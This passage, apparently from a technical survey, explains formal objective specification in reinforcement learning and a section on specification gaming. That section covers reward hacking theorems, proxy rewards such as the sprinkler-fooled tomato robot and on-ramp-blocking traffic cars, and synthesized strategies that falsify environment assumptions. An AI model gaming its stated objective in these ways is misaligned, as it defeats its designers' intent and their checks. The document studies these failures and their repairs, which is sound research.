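Le and colleagues prove that no policy's expected limit average exceeds its probability of satisfying the condition, and that the two have the same maximum, so a policy within 0.01 of the best average is also within 0.01 of the best probability. But the translation does not preserve the ranking of all policies. A policy that satisfies the condition by a different routine from the one the machine has selected receives an average of 0, the same as a policy that fails.

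Such differences matter because training often stops before it finds an optimal policy. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares 17 ways of writing objectives by the policy rankings they can produce. One formalism is at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking that the other can. The paper determines whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs.

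*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, by Abel and colleagues, shows that ordinary rewards, which depend only on the latest transition, cannot express some tasks, whether a task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of runs. As an example of the first kind, suppose a robot alternates between two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The designer accepts either side as long as the robot uses the same one in both corridors. If an ordinary reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then either side is an optimal choice in each corridor. Keeping left in one and right in the other is then optimal too, so no ordinary reward makes exactly the two acceptable policies optimal. A reward machine can do this by remembering the last side and giving a reward of 1 when the robot repeats it.

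Among the formalisms that Subramani and colleagues compare, reward machines with a discounted sum, LTL formulas and limit averages can each express a ranking that neither of the other two can:

| Formalism | What it cannot express | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine with discounted sum | "Never leaving the room is best, and any chance of leaving at each step, however small, is equally bad" | A tiny change in the policy changes the value only slightly |
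| LTL | A strict order of three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment | Each run either satisfies the formula or doesn't |
| Limit average | A preference between policies that differ only in their first steps | A finite beginning does not affect the average |

The limit averages in this comparison use rewards without memory. The translation of omega-regular conditions needs reward machines with limit averages, which are not among the 17 formalisms. The results therefore don't contradict that translation, which in any case preserves only the best policies and not the ranking of policies.

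Some formalisms can express far more. For example, a designer may want an outcome to have a probability of at least 0.5 and not care about further increases. Assigning a number to each run and taking the expected value cannot express this, because a higher probability of a good run always raises the expectation. The designer can express it by applying a threshold function to the expected value. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no method can efficiently optimise the most expressive formalisms in general, so they advise designers to choose a formalism to suit the task.

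### Learning that succeeds only in the limit

Even after a correct translation, the agent must still solve a limit-average problem in an unknown environment. Le and colleagues reduce this to a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, a standard algorithm uses the discount factor γ = 1 − 1/k to look for a policy within 1/k of the discounted optimum, and fails with probability 1/k². Because these probabilities have a finite sum (about 1.64), with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail.

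The other rounds eventually produce policies that are optimal for the limit average. Once γ is close enough to 1, a policy with a lower long-run average also has a lower discounted sum, and the error eventually becomes too small for the agent to choose that policy. This shows that an agent can learn every omega-regular objective in the limit, which Alur and colleagues had left as an open question. But nobody can tell from the data when the last bad round is over.

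Designers would prefer a guarantee with a fixed number of samples. Discounted sums have one, called PAC-MDP, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". With probability at least 1 − p, at most N of the policies the algorithm outputs fall more than ε short of the optimum. The bound N may depend on p, ε, and the sizes of the environment and specification, but not on the transition probabilities.

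Alur and colleagues prove that no algorithm has such a guarantee for safety conditions. Their argument is essentially about an agent that can stay forever in either of two rooms. One is safe, and in the other the floor gives way with a probability of one in a million per step. If the agent tests each room for 100,000 steps, there is a 90% chance that nothing happens in either. The data then look the same whichever room is faulty, but an agent that stays in the faulty room will eventually fall with probability 1. More samples would reveal this fault, but not one with a probability of one in a billion. Since N has to be fixed without knowing the probability, there is always some environment in which N samples are too few.

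The discounted sum avoids this problem because it barely distinguishes the rooms. With weight 1 for each safe step and γ = 0.99, the safe room has value 100 and the faulty one about 99.99, so a learner that picks the faulty room is still nearly optimal by this measure. Alur and colleagues show that changing the environment does not remove this limitation. If each simulated step uses at most a fixed number of real steps, no reduction to discounted rewards can ensure that nearly optimal policies for the reward are also nearly optimal for safety.

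A finite amount of training can give a guarantee if the designer knows more about the environment. For example, if the designer knows that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, then 4,603 uneventful steps in a room show with 99% confidence that it is safe. A deadline also helps. If the agent only has to stay safe for 10,000 steps, choosing the wrong room lowers its probability of success by about one percentage point. A designer who can justify either assumption should write it into the specification, because without one, no finite amount of training can establish that the agent will stay safe forever.

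### Learning without restarts

Many learning algorithms repeatedly reset the environment to its initial state. A power station or a delivery network usually cannot be reset, so its controller has to learn during one continuous run. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) develop a method for such cases in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*. They use average rewards because discounted algorithms tend to become unstable as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

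The method covers absolute liveness conditions, which remain satisfied when any finite prefix is added to a word that satisfies them. "Eventually a", "infinitely often a" and "eventually always a" are absolute liveness conditions, but "always a" is not, since one bad step at the start would violate it permanently. The environment must also be communicating, so that the agent can get from every state to every other. In such an environment, the best probability of satisfying an absolute liveness condition is either 0 or 1, because a mistake never rules out later success.

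The learning algorithm, Differential Q-learning, keeps a table Q(s, a) that estimates how good action a is in state s, and a running estimate r̄ of the best average reward. After a step from s to s′ with reward r, it computes the error

d = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. It then adds a small multiple of d to Q(s, a) and a smaller or larger multiple to r̄. The estimate r̄ converges to the best average if the environment is communicating and the agent keeps trying every action.

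The product of the environment and an automaton may not be communicating even when the environment is. For the condition "eventually always a, or eventually always not a", an automaton can have one accepting state for each alternative and no path between them. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton to its initial state while the environment continues as before. The reward is 1 for each accepting transition, a negative number c for each reset, and 0 for everything else. If the automaton is nondeterministic, the agent chooses the automaton's transitions as part of its own actions. The method therefore needs an automaton whose transitions can be chosen without knowledge of the future, in any MDP, without lowering the best achievable probability of satisfying the condition. Such an automaton exists for every omega-regular condition.

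This reward depends only on labels, but it does not contradict the proof that label-only machines fail for "infinitely often". That proof relies on an action that may lead to a dead end. A communicating environment has no dead ends, so the agent never has to choose between frequent visits and certain ones.

The guarantee has two weaknesses. First, c has to be negative enough, and the threshold depends on the environment. If a policy collects 1 at 999 steps and resets at the thousandth, its average is positive unless c is −999 or lower. Second, the proof covers only memoryless policies on the product. For "eventually always a", an agent could see a once and leave, then see it twice and leave, then three times, with a reset each time. The resets become so rare that they don't affect the long-run average, which is 1, even though the agent keeps leaving a forever. The learning algorithm considers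 only memoryless policies, so it cannot return this one.

The same approach can combine an omega-regular condition with a second reward, as in the earlier example of a machine that earns 1 for each working step and must undergo service infinitely often. Kazemi and colleagues use a reward machine that, with a small probability β at each step, enters a mode in which every step earns less than the worst ordinary reward. The mode ends when the agent produces an accepting transition, which in the example is a service. With β = 0.001, the mode starts after about 1,000 ordinary steps on average. The learned policy has finite memory and can come as close to the best average reward as the designer asks, and a further step converts it into an optimal policy with infinite memory. Like ε in the earlier example, β affects the result by determining how often the machine gets serviced.

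Kazemi and colleagues ran Differential Q-learning on several communicating environments with absolute liveness conditions, building the product during learning. They report that it reliably found optimal policies without restarts, including in cases where earlier discounted methods failed because the product was not communicating. Its training time was competitive with methods that could restart. All the environments satisfied the theorem's assumptions, so the results don't show how the method performs when mistakes are irreversible.

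### Extra rewards that leave the optimum unchanged

A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the agent little to learn from. The designer can add intermediate rewards, but most additions also change which policy is optimal. Over infinite runs, three changes always preserve the optimal policy for both discounted sums and limit averages: multiplying every weight by the same positive number, adding the same constant to every weight, and potential-based shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999.

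For shaping, the designer gives each state s of the product a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum, the term γΦ(s′) from each step cancels the term −Φ(s′) from the next. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the initial state, and every policy receives that same amount.

In the wood-and-iron task, the original reward is 1 on completion. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the potentials are 0 for having nothing, 0.3 for having one material, 0.6 for having both, and 0 once the task is done. The first material then earns 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, the second earns 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.24, and using the factory earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. If these happen in three successive steps, the discounted sum is

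0.27 + 0.9 × 0.24 + 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.81

which is exactly what the original reward gives for finishing at the third step. The agent now gets its first feedback after one step instead of three. If it waits for a step with one material in hand, it loses 0.03. That charge is essential to the cancellation, and a designer who keeps the bonuses but removes the charges changes the objective.

Under the limit average, the added term is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). After n steps, these terms sum to Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), which stays bounded, so their average approaches 0. In training, episodes often stop early, which leaves the last state's potential in the discounted sum. Setting that potential to 0 in the final step removes the leftover term.

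Kazemi and colleagues also describe how the program can reset the automaton immediately, and apply the cost c, when it can no longer reach an accepting transition. A run that continued from there would have failed anyway, so the optimal policies remain the same, and the agent spends less time on runs that cannot succeed.

### Partial credit for partial success

A designer can change the objective itself to measure degrees of success, instead of adding rewards to a yes-or-no objective. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) does this for LTL on finite runs, which suits training in episodes. Each proposition has a value between 0 and 1, which can represent, for example, how close a robot arm is to its target. "Not" turns x into 1 − x, "and" takes the smaller of two values, "eventually" takes the largest value in the run, and "always" takes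 the smallest.

A program translates the formula into a monitor, a finite-state machine with registers that store numbers. For "eventually at the target", one register stores the greatest closeness so far. If the arm's closeness is 0.2, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 in successive steps, the monitor gives rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. A yes-or-no monitor would give 0 each time, because the arm never reaches the target. For safety formulas, a violation fixes the reward at zero or a negative number for the rest of the run. The monitor's number of states and transitions grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

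Adalat and Belardinelli compared agents trained with quantitative monitors, yes-or-no monitors or hand-written rewards. They measured how soon the reward settled, meaning that its moving average over episodes differed by no more than a set tolerance across several successive checkpoints. Since a reward can also settle on a poor policy, they scored how much of each task the agents completed. The quantitative monitors did at least as well as the yes-or-no monitors throughout. In environments where degrees of success carried useful information, agents trained with quantitative monitors completed more of each task and converged faster, and in some cases they also beat those trained with hand-written rewards.

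The task score in these experiments also measured degree of success, so the results don't show that the agents satisfied the original formula more often. Because the monitor gives a reward at every step, the total can be higher for a near miss than for a success. An arm that stays at closeness 0.9 throughout a ten-step episode receives 9, while an arm that is at 0 for four steps and then reaches the target receives 6. The yes-or-no monitor would give the first arm 0 and the second 6, so only the second would count as a success.

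## Whether an exact objective can still be gamed

The methods described so far suggest an optimistic argument about specification gaming:

1. A weighted automaton and an aggregator state the objective exactly.
2. The designer can compute the value of any behaviour.
3. The designer can compute the optimal behaviour and inspect it before training an agent.
4. The agent therefore has nothing left to exploit.

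The three premises hold only under certain conditions. Even when they all hold, the conclusion doesn't follow, because none of them is about what the designer wanted.

### What the premises cover

An automaton scores labels exactly, but the labelling function determines when a label holds. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. When the robot stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes appear to be watered, and the stated reward is based on that appearance. An automaton that gives weight 1 for the label "watered" would be exact here, but the robot could still collect the weight while the plants stayed dry.

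The designer can compute the value of a behaviour that has a finite description, such as a repeating word or a finite-memory policy in a known MDP. If the transition probabilities are unknown, the designer can only estimate a policy's value from samples.

Inspecting the optimal behaviour also requires a model of the environment, and the model may be wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) contains an example that can be pictured as a robot that earns 1 per step until it breaks. One of its two actions is harmless, and the other breaks the robot with probability 0.01. If the model swaps the two actions, each probability is off by only 0.01. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, always taking the dangerous action is then worth 100 in the model and 50.3 in reality, and the values are reversed for the harmless action. A designer inspecting the computed optimum would find nothing wrong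 with it and install the worse policy.

The paper proves that this is the worst case for a model with errors of this size. If the model and reality rank two policies in opposite orders, the smaller of the two gaps is at most 49.7 for γ = 0.99, or 0.83 for γ = 0.9. A shorter horizon therefore makes the inspection more reliable.

### Two different comparisons

If the labels and the model are correct and the agent learns the computed optimum, the designer can be sure that the agent's behaviour meets the specification. The specification may still not match the designer's intent, and an algorithm can check this only if someone also writes the intent down formally.

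Penalizing every grant ranks the late server above the prompt one. The guaranteed values that produce this ranking are correct, but the automaton contains no sign that a designer who dislikes delay wanted the opposite ranking. The designer could write the intent as a second automaton and run the inclusion check, but that automaton is also a formal statement and may miss the intent too.

People can also judge individual behaviours without any formal statement, but this tests the specification only on the behaviours they look at. The round trip in a five-cell corridor, with 15 pairs of cell and automaton state and two actions, has 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic memoryless policies and infinitely many randomised ones. An objective that looks right on the few policies a designer checks may be wrong on the others.

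### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this problem precise. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected discounted sums of a policy π under two reward functions. The rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Let J₁ be the stated objective and J₂ the intended one. The pair is hackable if there are policies π and π′ such that moving from π to π′ increases J₁ but decreases J₂, and unhackable otherwise. Neither policy has to be optimal.

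Some pairs of rewards are unhackable for uninteresting reasons, either because the two are equivalent or because one is trivial. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the set identically, and a reward is trivial if it gives all of them the same value.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean any selection of three rooms. Its value is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans:

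| Intended reward for attic, bedroom, kitchen | Stated reward | Hackable? | Reversed preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | The stated reward favours the attic alone over the bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | The stated reward favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen alone |

Leaving out a room or rounding the rewards is sometimes harmless, but a designer who doesn't have the intended numbers can't tell when.

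### The theorem for stochastic policies

The robot in this example either cleans a room or doesn't. Skalse and colleagues show that almost no pair of rewards stays unhackable once the agent can also randomise. Their theorem assumes:

- a finite MDP with at least two actions, in which the agent can reach every state;
- a discount factor below 1, the same for both rewards;
- rewards that depend only on the latest transition;
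- a set of memoryless policies that contains an open set.

The last condition means that for some policies in the set, every small enough change to their action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Under these conditions, any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on the set are equivalent on it. The theorem has no other conditions on the transition probabilities.

The last condition holds for the set of all stochastic memoryless policies, the set of policies whose value is within some ε > 0 of the optimum, and the set of policies that, in every state, give some action a probability of at least δ < 1. The paper's abstract mentions only the case where one of the rewards is constant, but the theorem also allows equivalent rewards.

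#### Three outcomes

A small example shows the cause. Suppose a task has three possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Intended value | Stated value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 |

Both objectives rank the outcomes in the same order, so a designer who compares the outcomes in pairs finds no disagreement. Suppose the agent's policy leads to A or C with equal probability, which gives an expected value of 1.5 under both objectives. Switching to a policy that always leads to B raises the stated value from 1.5 to 2 but lowers the intended value from 1.5 to 1. The switch raises the stated value and lowers the intended one whenever the original chance of C is between 1/3 and 2/3.

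Expected values depend on how far apart the values of outcomes are, as well as their order. If the stated values of A and C are 0 and 3, only a stated value of 1 for B prevents every such reversal. More generally, the stated values must equal the intended values multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant.

#### Why the proof works

The proof describes each policy by its visit counts. The count F(s, a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. A policy's value is then

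J(π) = Σ R(s, a)·F(s, a)

which is linear in the counts. If the counts are the coordinates of a point, all points with the same value under one reward lie on a flat surface.

For any policy in the open set, each reward has a flat surface through the policy's point, where all points have equal reward. If two rewards have different surfaces, some nearby points lie above one surface and below the other. Because the set is open, those points belong to policies the agent can use, so the rewards are hackable. Two non-trivial unhackable rewards therefore have the same surfaces, which means the same policies are tied under both. Since the two rewards also never order a pair of policies in opposite ways, they give the same ranking of all policies.

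### From rewards to automata

Skalse and colleagues prove their theorem for rewards without memory. The extension to automata here is inferred from their proof and is not a published result.

If the stated and intended objectives are both deterministic discounted-sum automata with the same γ, running them alongside the environment gives a product whose states are triples of an environment state and two automaton states. Once unreachable triples are removed, each automaton's weights are an ordinary reward on this product, so the theorem applies. Unless the automata are equivalent or one is trivial, they rank some pair of policies on the triples in opposite orders, so adding memory to the stated automaton does not in general prevent gaming.

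The proof doesn't extend to every case:

- **An agent that sees only the stated automaton.** Its policies can't depend on the state of the intended automaton, so they need not contain an open set of policies on the triples.
- **Limit averages.** These are linear in long-run visit frequencies, but the proof also has to recover the policy from the frequencies. That is impossible in a state the agent leaves for good, such as *outbound* in the round trip, because its frequency is 0 whatever the agent does there.
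- **Supremum and limit superior.** Suppose an agent starts with equal probability in a state of weight 10 or a state of weight 0. If it always stays where it is, its expected supremum is 5. If it switches state at every step, the expected supremum is 10, although it visits each state equally often on average. The same numbers hold for the limit superior, so neither is a linear function of the weights and visit frequencies.
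- **Different discount factors or aggregators.** The visit counts themselves depend on γ, so the two objectives aren't linear in the same coordinates.

In the last case, the three schedules already give examples of reversals. Raising γ from 0.8 to 0.9 reverses the order of Quick and Steady, and replacing the limit average with the limit superior reverses the order of Steady and Bursty. A designer who chooses the right weights but the wrong γ can therefore write a hackable objective.

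A different argument closes these gaps for an agent that can toss a coin once at the start and remember the result. It can follow one policy with probability λ and another with probability 1 − λ, and under any aggregator its expected value is the weighted average of the two policies' expected values. Skalse and colleagues use such mixtures for policies that may depend on history. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that the argument needs only the linearity of expectation.

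Suppose π and π′ have the same value under the stated objective, but π has a higher value under the intended one. Suppose also that some third policy has a different stated value. If that value is higher, the agent can follow the third policy with a tiny probability and π′ otherwise. This mixture scores higher than π on the stated objective but still lower on the intended one. If the third policy's stated value is lower, mixing a little of it into π gives a policy that scores lower than π′ on the stated objective but still higher on the intended one. Two non-trivial unhackable objectives must therefore agree on every tie, which makes them equivalent.

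This covers every case in the list if the designer scores policies by expected value. It doesn't cover guaranteed values, because the worst case of a mixture isn't always the average of the two worst cases.

### Does only the optimum matter?

One objection is that designers need only the best policy, not a ranking of bad ones. If the agent in the three-outcome example can secure C for certain, both objectives make C optimal, and the error in the value of B does no harm once training is complete. The translations of omega-regular conditions preserve only the best policies, so they too can be hackable and still yield an optimal policy. The objection is strong when the designer knows the environment and can install the computed optimum.

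It is weaker when the environment is unknown. Suppose the agent can't secure C and must choose between B for certain and an even gamble between A and C. The stated objective now makes B optimal, although the gamble has the higher intended value. The same small error that was harmless when the agent could secure C now determines its behaviour.

Skalse and colleagues also point out that learning algorithms often settle on suboptimal policies, and their theorem applies to policies within any ε of the optimum. However, the theorem doesn't establish how large the reversals are. If both objectives have the same optimum, reversals very close to it may do little harm.

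When the two optima differ, more training can make the agent worse. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains this geometrically. The possible visit frequencies form a convex polytope, a many-dimensional solid with flat sides. Training by steepest ascent moves through the polytope in the direction that raises the stated value fastest. When it reaches a side, it must turn and follow that side.

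For example, suppose an agent divides its time between idling and two tasks, X and Y. Idling is worth 0 under both objectives. Each step on X has a stated and intended value of 2, and each step on Y has a stated value of 3 and an intended value of 1. An agent that starts out idling moves in a straight line until it spends 20% of its time on X and 80% on Y:

| Stage of training | Time on X | Time on Y | Stated value | Intended value |
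|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| No idle time left | 20% | 80% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Stated optimum | 0% | 100% | 3 | 1 |

Once no idle time is left, the agent can raise the stated value only by replacing X with Y, which lowers the intended value. The paper uses this analysis to derive a method for stopping early.

### Finite sets of policies

The theorem requires the policy set to contain an open set, so it does not apply to finite sets such as the deterministic memoryless policies, which always include an optimal policy for a discounted sum. Skalse and colleagues prove that on a finite set, for every reward there is another non-trivial reward that is unhackable with respect to it and not equivalent to it.

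One can find the partner by gradually changing the reward into its negative, which reverses every preference. Each preference must become a tie before it reverses. At the first such tie, the changed reward has lost a distinction that the original makes, but it does not yet contradict the original.

The theorem as originally stated requires only that two policies have different visit counts, which isn't enough. If the set contains exactly two policies and a reward ranks one above the other, any other non-trivial reward either ranks them the same way, and is equivalent, or ranks them the opposite way, and is hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects the theorem by requiring that the policies' visit counts don't all lie on one line.

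The result guarantees that a suitable partner exists, but the designer's reward may not be one. Partners can also be scarce. Skalse and colleagues examined an environment with two states, two actions and four deterministic policies. Rewards can produce 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies. In each of the 12, only one pair of policies can become tied without making all four equal.

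Randomising can remove the protection. The robot with intended rewards of 1, 1, 1 and stated rewards of 1, 1, 0 is safe if it can only choose which rooms to clean. If it can also toss a coin, it could always clean the kitchen and clean the attic half the time, which has an intended value of 1.5 and a stated value of 0.5. Cleaning only the attic has a value of 1 under both, so the worse policy has the higher stated value. Most learning agents randomise to explore, and if their action probabilities can vary freely, even within a narrow range, the theorem applies again.

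A designer can instead ask for a guarantee about very few policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) considers only two, a trusted reference policy and the policy optimal for a repaired reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the repaired and true rewards are unhackable on this pair, so replacing the reference policy with the new one can't lower the value under the true reward.

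### A looser definition

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. It treats the stated and intended rewards symmetrically, so a pair can count as hackable because some complicated behaviour scores low on the stated reward and high on the intended one. An agent learning to wash dishes, for example, is unlikely to come across a solution to climate change. They also stress that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Pan and colleagues (2022), whose experiments they cite, built proxy rewards by hand for nine settings and observed hacking in five.

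Laidlaw and colleagues object that an unhackable proxy has to match the true reward up to scaling, which real proxies seldom do. They start from how designers choose a proxy, by imagining typical behaviour and picking a measure that works for it. In traffic control, for instance, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as people drive normally.

Reward hacking is therefore defined relative to a base policy, such as a model of human driving. A stated reward is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the intended reward is r > 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy scores lower on the intended reward than the base policy does. In the traffic simulation, the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved fast while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

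The definition leads to a bound. Measure each policy's gain over the base policy in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy. Then

intended gain ≥ (1/r)·(stated gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²))

where χ² measures how far the new policy's visit frequencies are from those of the base policy. With r = 0.8, a stated gain of 0.9 and χ² = 1, the intended gain is at least 0.375. If the agent has to move further from the base policy for the same stated gain, so that χ² = 4, the bound falls to −0.375 and no longer rules out hacking.

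The bound also requires the new policy to do only things that the base policy sometimes does. In the example with three outcomes, if the base policy is the even gamble between A and C, the stated and intended values agree on both outcomes, so r is 1. But an agent that switches to B still lowers the intended value from 1.5 to 1. The same problem arises in an automaton when the base policy never reaches some state, since the correlation doesn't depend on the weights there.

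Laidlaw and colleagues tested training methods that penalise distance from the base policy. Language-model developers usually penalise changes in the action probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The bound suggests penalising χ² on visit frequencies instead. The table gives the median intended reward over five training runs, where higher is better:

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on visits |
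|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic measures | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the base policy in all five environments, so each case counts as hacking under the definition. With the χ² penalty on visits, it did better than the base policy in all five. For the language model, actions and visits are equivalent, so the last two columns differ only in how they measure distance.

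These results use the best penalty strength for each method, and finding it required the intended reward. The correlation r is also unknown until someone scores a sample of behaviour by the intended standard. This is much less work than writing down the whole intent, but it still requires some independent measure of that intent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only a value of r and trains the agent against the worst reward that has this correlation with the proxy. The resulting policies had a better worst-case reward than those of Laidlaw and colleagues in every environment tested.

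### Narrow tasks

Some tasks may be small enough to specify completely. The theorem allows this, since a stated objective equivalent to the intended one is unhackable. For a server with one client, the designer may care only about delay and unneeded grants. If the designer can say how many steps of delay are as bad as one unneeded grant, an automaton can express the whole intent.

Skalse and colleagues are sceptical of rewards for narrow tasks. They suggest treating such a reward as a proxy for one that includes everything people value. A reward for clean plates, for example, leaves out noise, wasted water and broken glasses. The two rewards are then almost never equivalent, so the pair is hackable. Skalse and colleagues suggest using narrow rewards to find a policy in a safe setting, then validating it before deployment. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a definition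 this strict.

How far the scepticism applies depends on what the agent can affect. A server that can only give or withhold grants cannot break a glass, so its objective need not mention glasses. A robot arm with an equally simple objective can earn the same stated reward through many policies that differ in what they break. The specification of a narrow task can therefore be complete only if the agent's choices affect little else that people care about.

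## How gaming shows in formal objectives, and the repairs

Even a server that can only give or withhold grants can meet its specification in ways its designer did not intend. Earlier sections described two such ways: serving requests less and less often, and causing finite harm, which a limit average does not count. An agent can also make a specification's assumptions false, satisfy a condition that demands too little, or make a label true when the fact it stands for is not.

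### Making the assumption false

Few systems can cope with every possible environment, so designers often write "if the environment behaves, the system serves". An implication is also true when its "if" part is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises a win provided that no player gets hurt, and who can keep the promise by injuring one of the team's own players shortly before the end. Their formal example is

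(□◇r ∧ □(r → ○(¬r W g))) → □(r → ○g)

Here ○ means "in the next step", and ¬r W g means that no request arrives before the next grant, or ever if no grant comes. If the environment sends infinitely many requests and never sends another before a grant, the formula requires the server to give a grant one step after each request.

A server that never gives a grant satisfies this formula. Suppose a request arrives at step 5. If the environment sends no more requests, it has sent only finitely many, which breaks the first half of the assumption. If it sends another, it breaks the second half, which forbids a new request before a grant. The assumption is false in both cases, so the implication is true.

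A server that answers every request in the next step also satisfies the formula, so the formula does not distinguish between the two servers. Adding weights can make the problem worse. If the designer also penalizes every grant, as in the earlier one-client example, the server that never gives a grant has a limit average of 1, the highest possible. The server that answers every request scores 1/2 when a request arrives in every second step.

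#### Four requirements

Bloem and colleagues argue that a system should meet four requirements, and that the implication captures only the first:

- Be correct: keep the guarantees whenever the assumptions hold.
- Don't be lazy: keep the guarantees as well as possible even when the assumptions fail. A flight-control system built for about 100 planes at a time should not stop serving all of them when one more arrives.
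- Never give up: if nothing can force success against the worst environment, act so that a less hostile one would still allow it.
- Cooperate: let the environment keep the assumptions, or help it to do so.

They also show how different approaches rank the four possible outcomes. Only the order within each column matters:

| Assumptions | Guarantees | Plain implication | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
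|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Kept | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Fail | Kept | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Hold | Broken | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fail | Broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the error-resilient ranking, the server that never gives a grant scores 1 and the server that answers requests scores 2. But this ranking doesn't help once the guarantees can no longer be met. Suppose a server must always answer every request at once but can give only one grant per step, and two requests arrive together. The server has to miss one, which permanently breaks the "always" guarantee, so the ranking gives it no reason to answer any later request. Methods for robust systems therefore count the steps that violate the guarantee, so that a server that misses one request ranks above a server that misses a thousand.

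Bloem and colleagues compare eleven approaches, none of which meets all four requirements. They judge that quantitative objectives prevent laziness but only partly ensure correctness, and do not address giving up or cooperation.

#### Assumptions the environment can always keep

The clearest sign of this kind of gaming is a computed strategy that prevents the assumption from holding. A designer can also detect the risk earlier by swapping the players' roles and checking whether the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. In the example, the environment cannot, because it needs a grant from the server before it may send its next request.

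The designer can remove the problem by replacing the assumption "requests keep coming" with "requests keep coming unless one is still waiting for a grant". The environment can then satisfy the assumption by staying silent after an unanswered request, so a server that never gives a grant violates its guarantee while the assumption holds.

In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) automatically compute assumptions of this kind for specifications that no system can satisfy. In their example, a server must eventually answer every request with a grant, but may not give a grant in the step after a cancel signal or another grant. An environment that cancels at every step makes this impossible. Assuming that there is never a cancel signal would make the specification satisfiable, but a server built on that assumption would ignore cancel signals. A better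 assumption is that each request is eventually followed by a step with a grant or without a cancel signal. The environment can always satisfy this assumption by no longer sending cancel signals.

The algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues first removes as few of the environment's moves as possible from the game. It then requires the environment to make some of the remaining moves infinitely often if it gets infinitely many chances to. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard. For Büchi and coBüchi conditions, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a set from which no move can be dropped, though a smaller set may exist. The designer still has to judge the result, because they show that a specification may have no single weakest assumption.

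Another repair leaves the assumption unchanged but reads the implication more strictly, so that the system must keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. It applies to GR(1) specifications, in which both the assumptions and the guarantees combine safety conditions with conditions that must hold infinitely often. The server that never gives a grant now fails, because it misses a grant at step 6 while the environment has broken no safety assumption. But Bloem and colleagues point out that this repair fails if each request only has to get a grant eventually. The server then never definitely breaks its guarantee at any step, so never giving a grant satisfies the specification again.

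#### Leaving the environment a way to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) excludes such strategies directly. Its example is a maze with three columns and two rows, in which walls force all traffic between the rows through the middle column. A robot must visit the upper left and lower right corners infinitely often. A moving obstacle, which is really another robot, must visit the other two corners infinitely often, which the specification lists as an assumption.

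The synthesis program slugs finds a strategy that satisfies the specification without doing the task. The robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then enters the lower left corner and stays there forever. The obstacle can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the specification requires nothing more of the robot.

Majumdar and colleagues require the strategy to be non-conflicting, meaning that after every finite beginning it allows, the environment can still continue in a way that fulfils its recurring assumptions. This rules out parking in the corner, because the obstacle could then never reach its goal. The designer cannot add this condition as another state or weight, because it concerns all possible continuations and an automaton reads only one behaviour at a time.

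The new algorithm computes four nested fixed points, where the usual one computes three. A fixed point here is a set of states that the algorithm grows or shrinks until it stops changing. Both algorithms need a number of symbolic steps that grows with the square of the number of states, but the new one was about ten times slower in the larger mazes with three columns:

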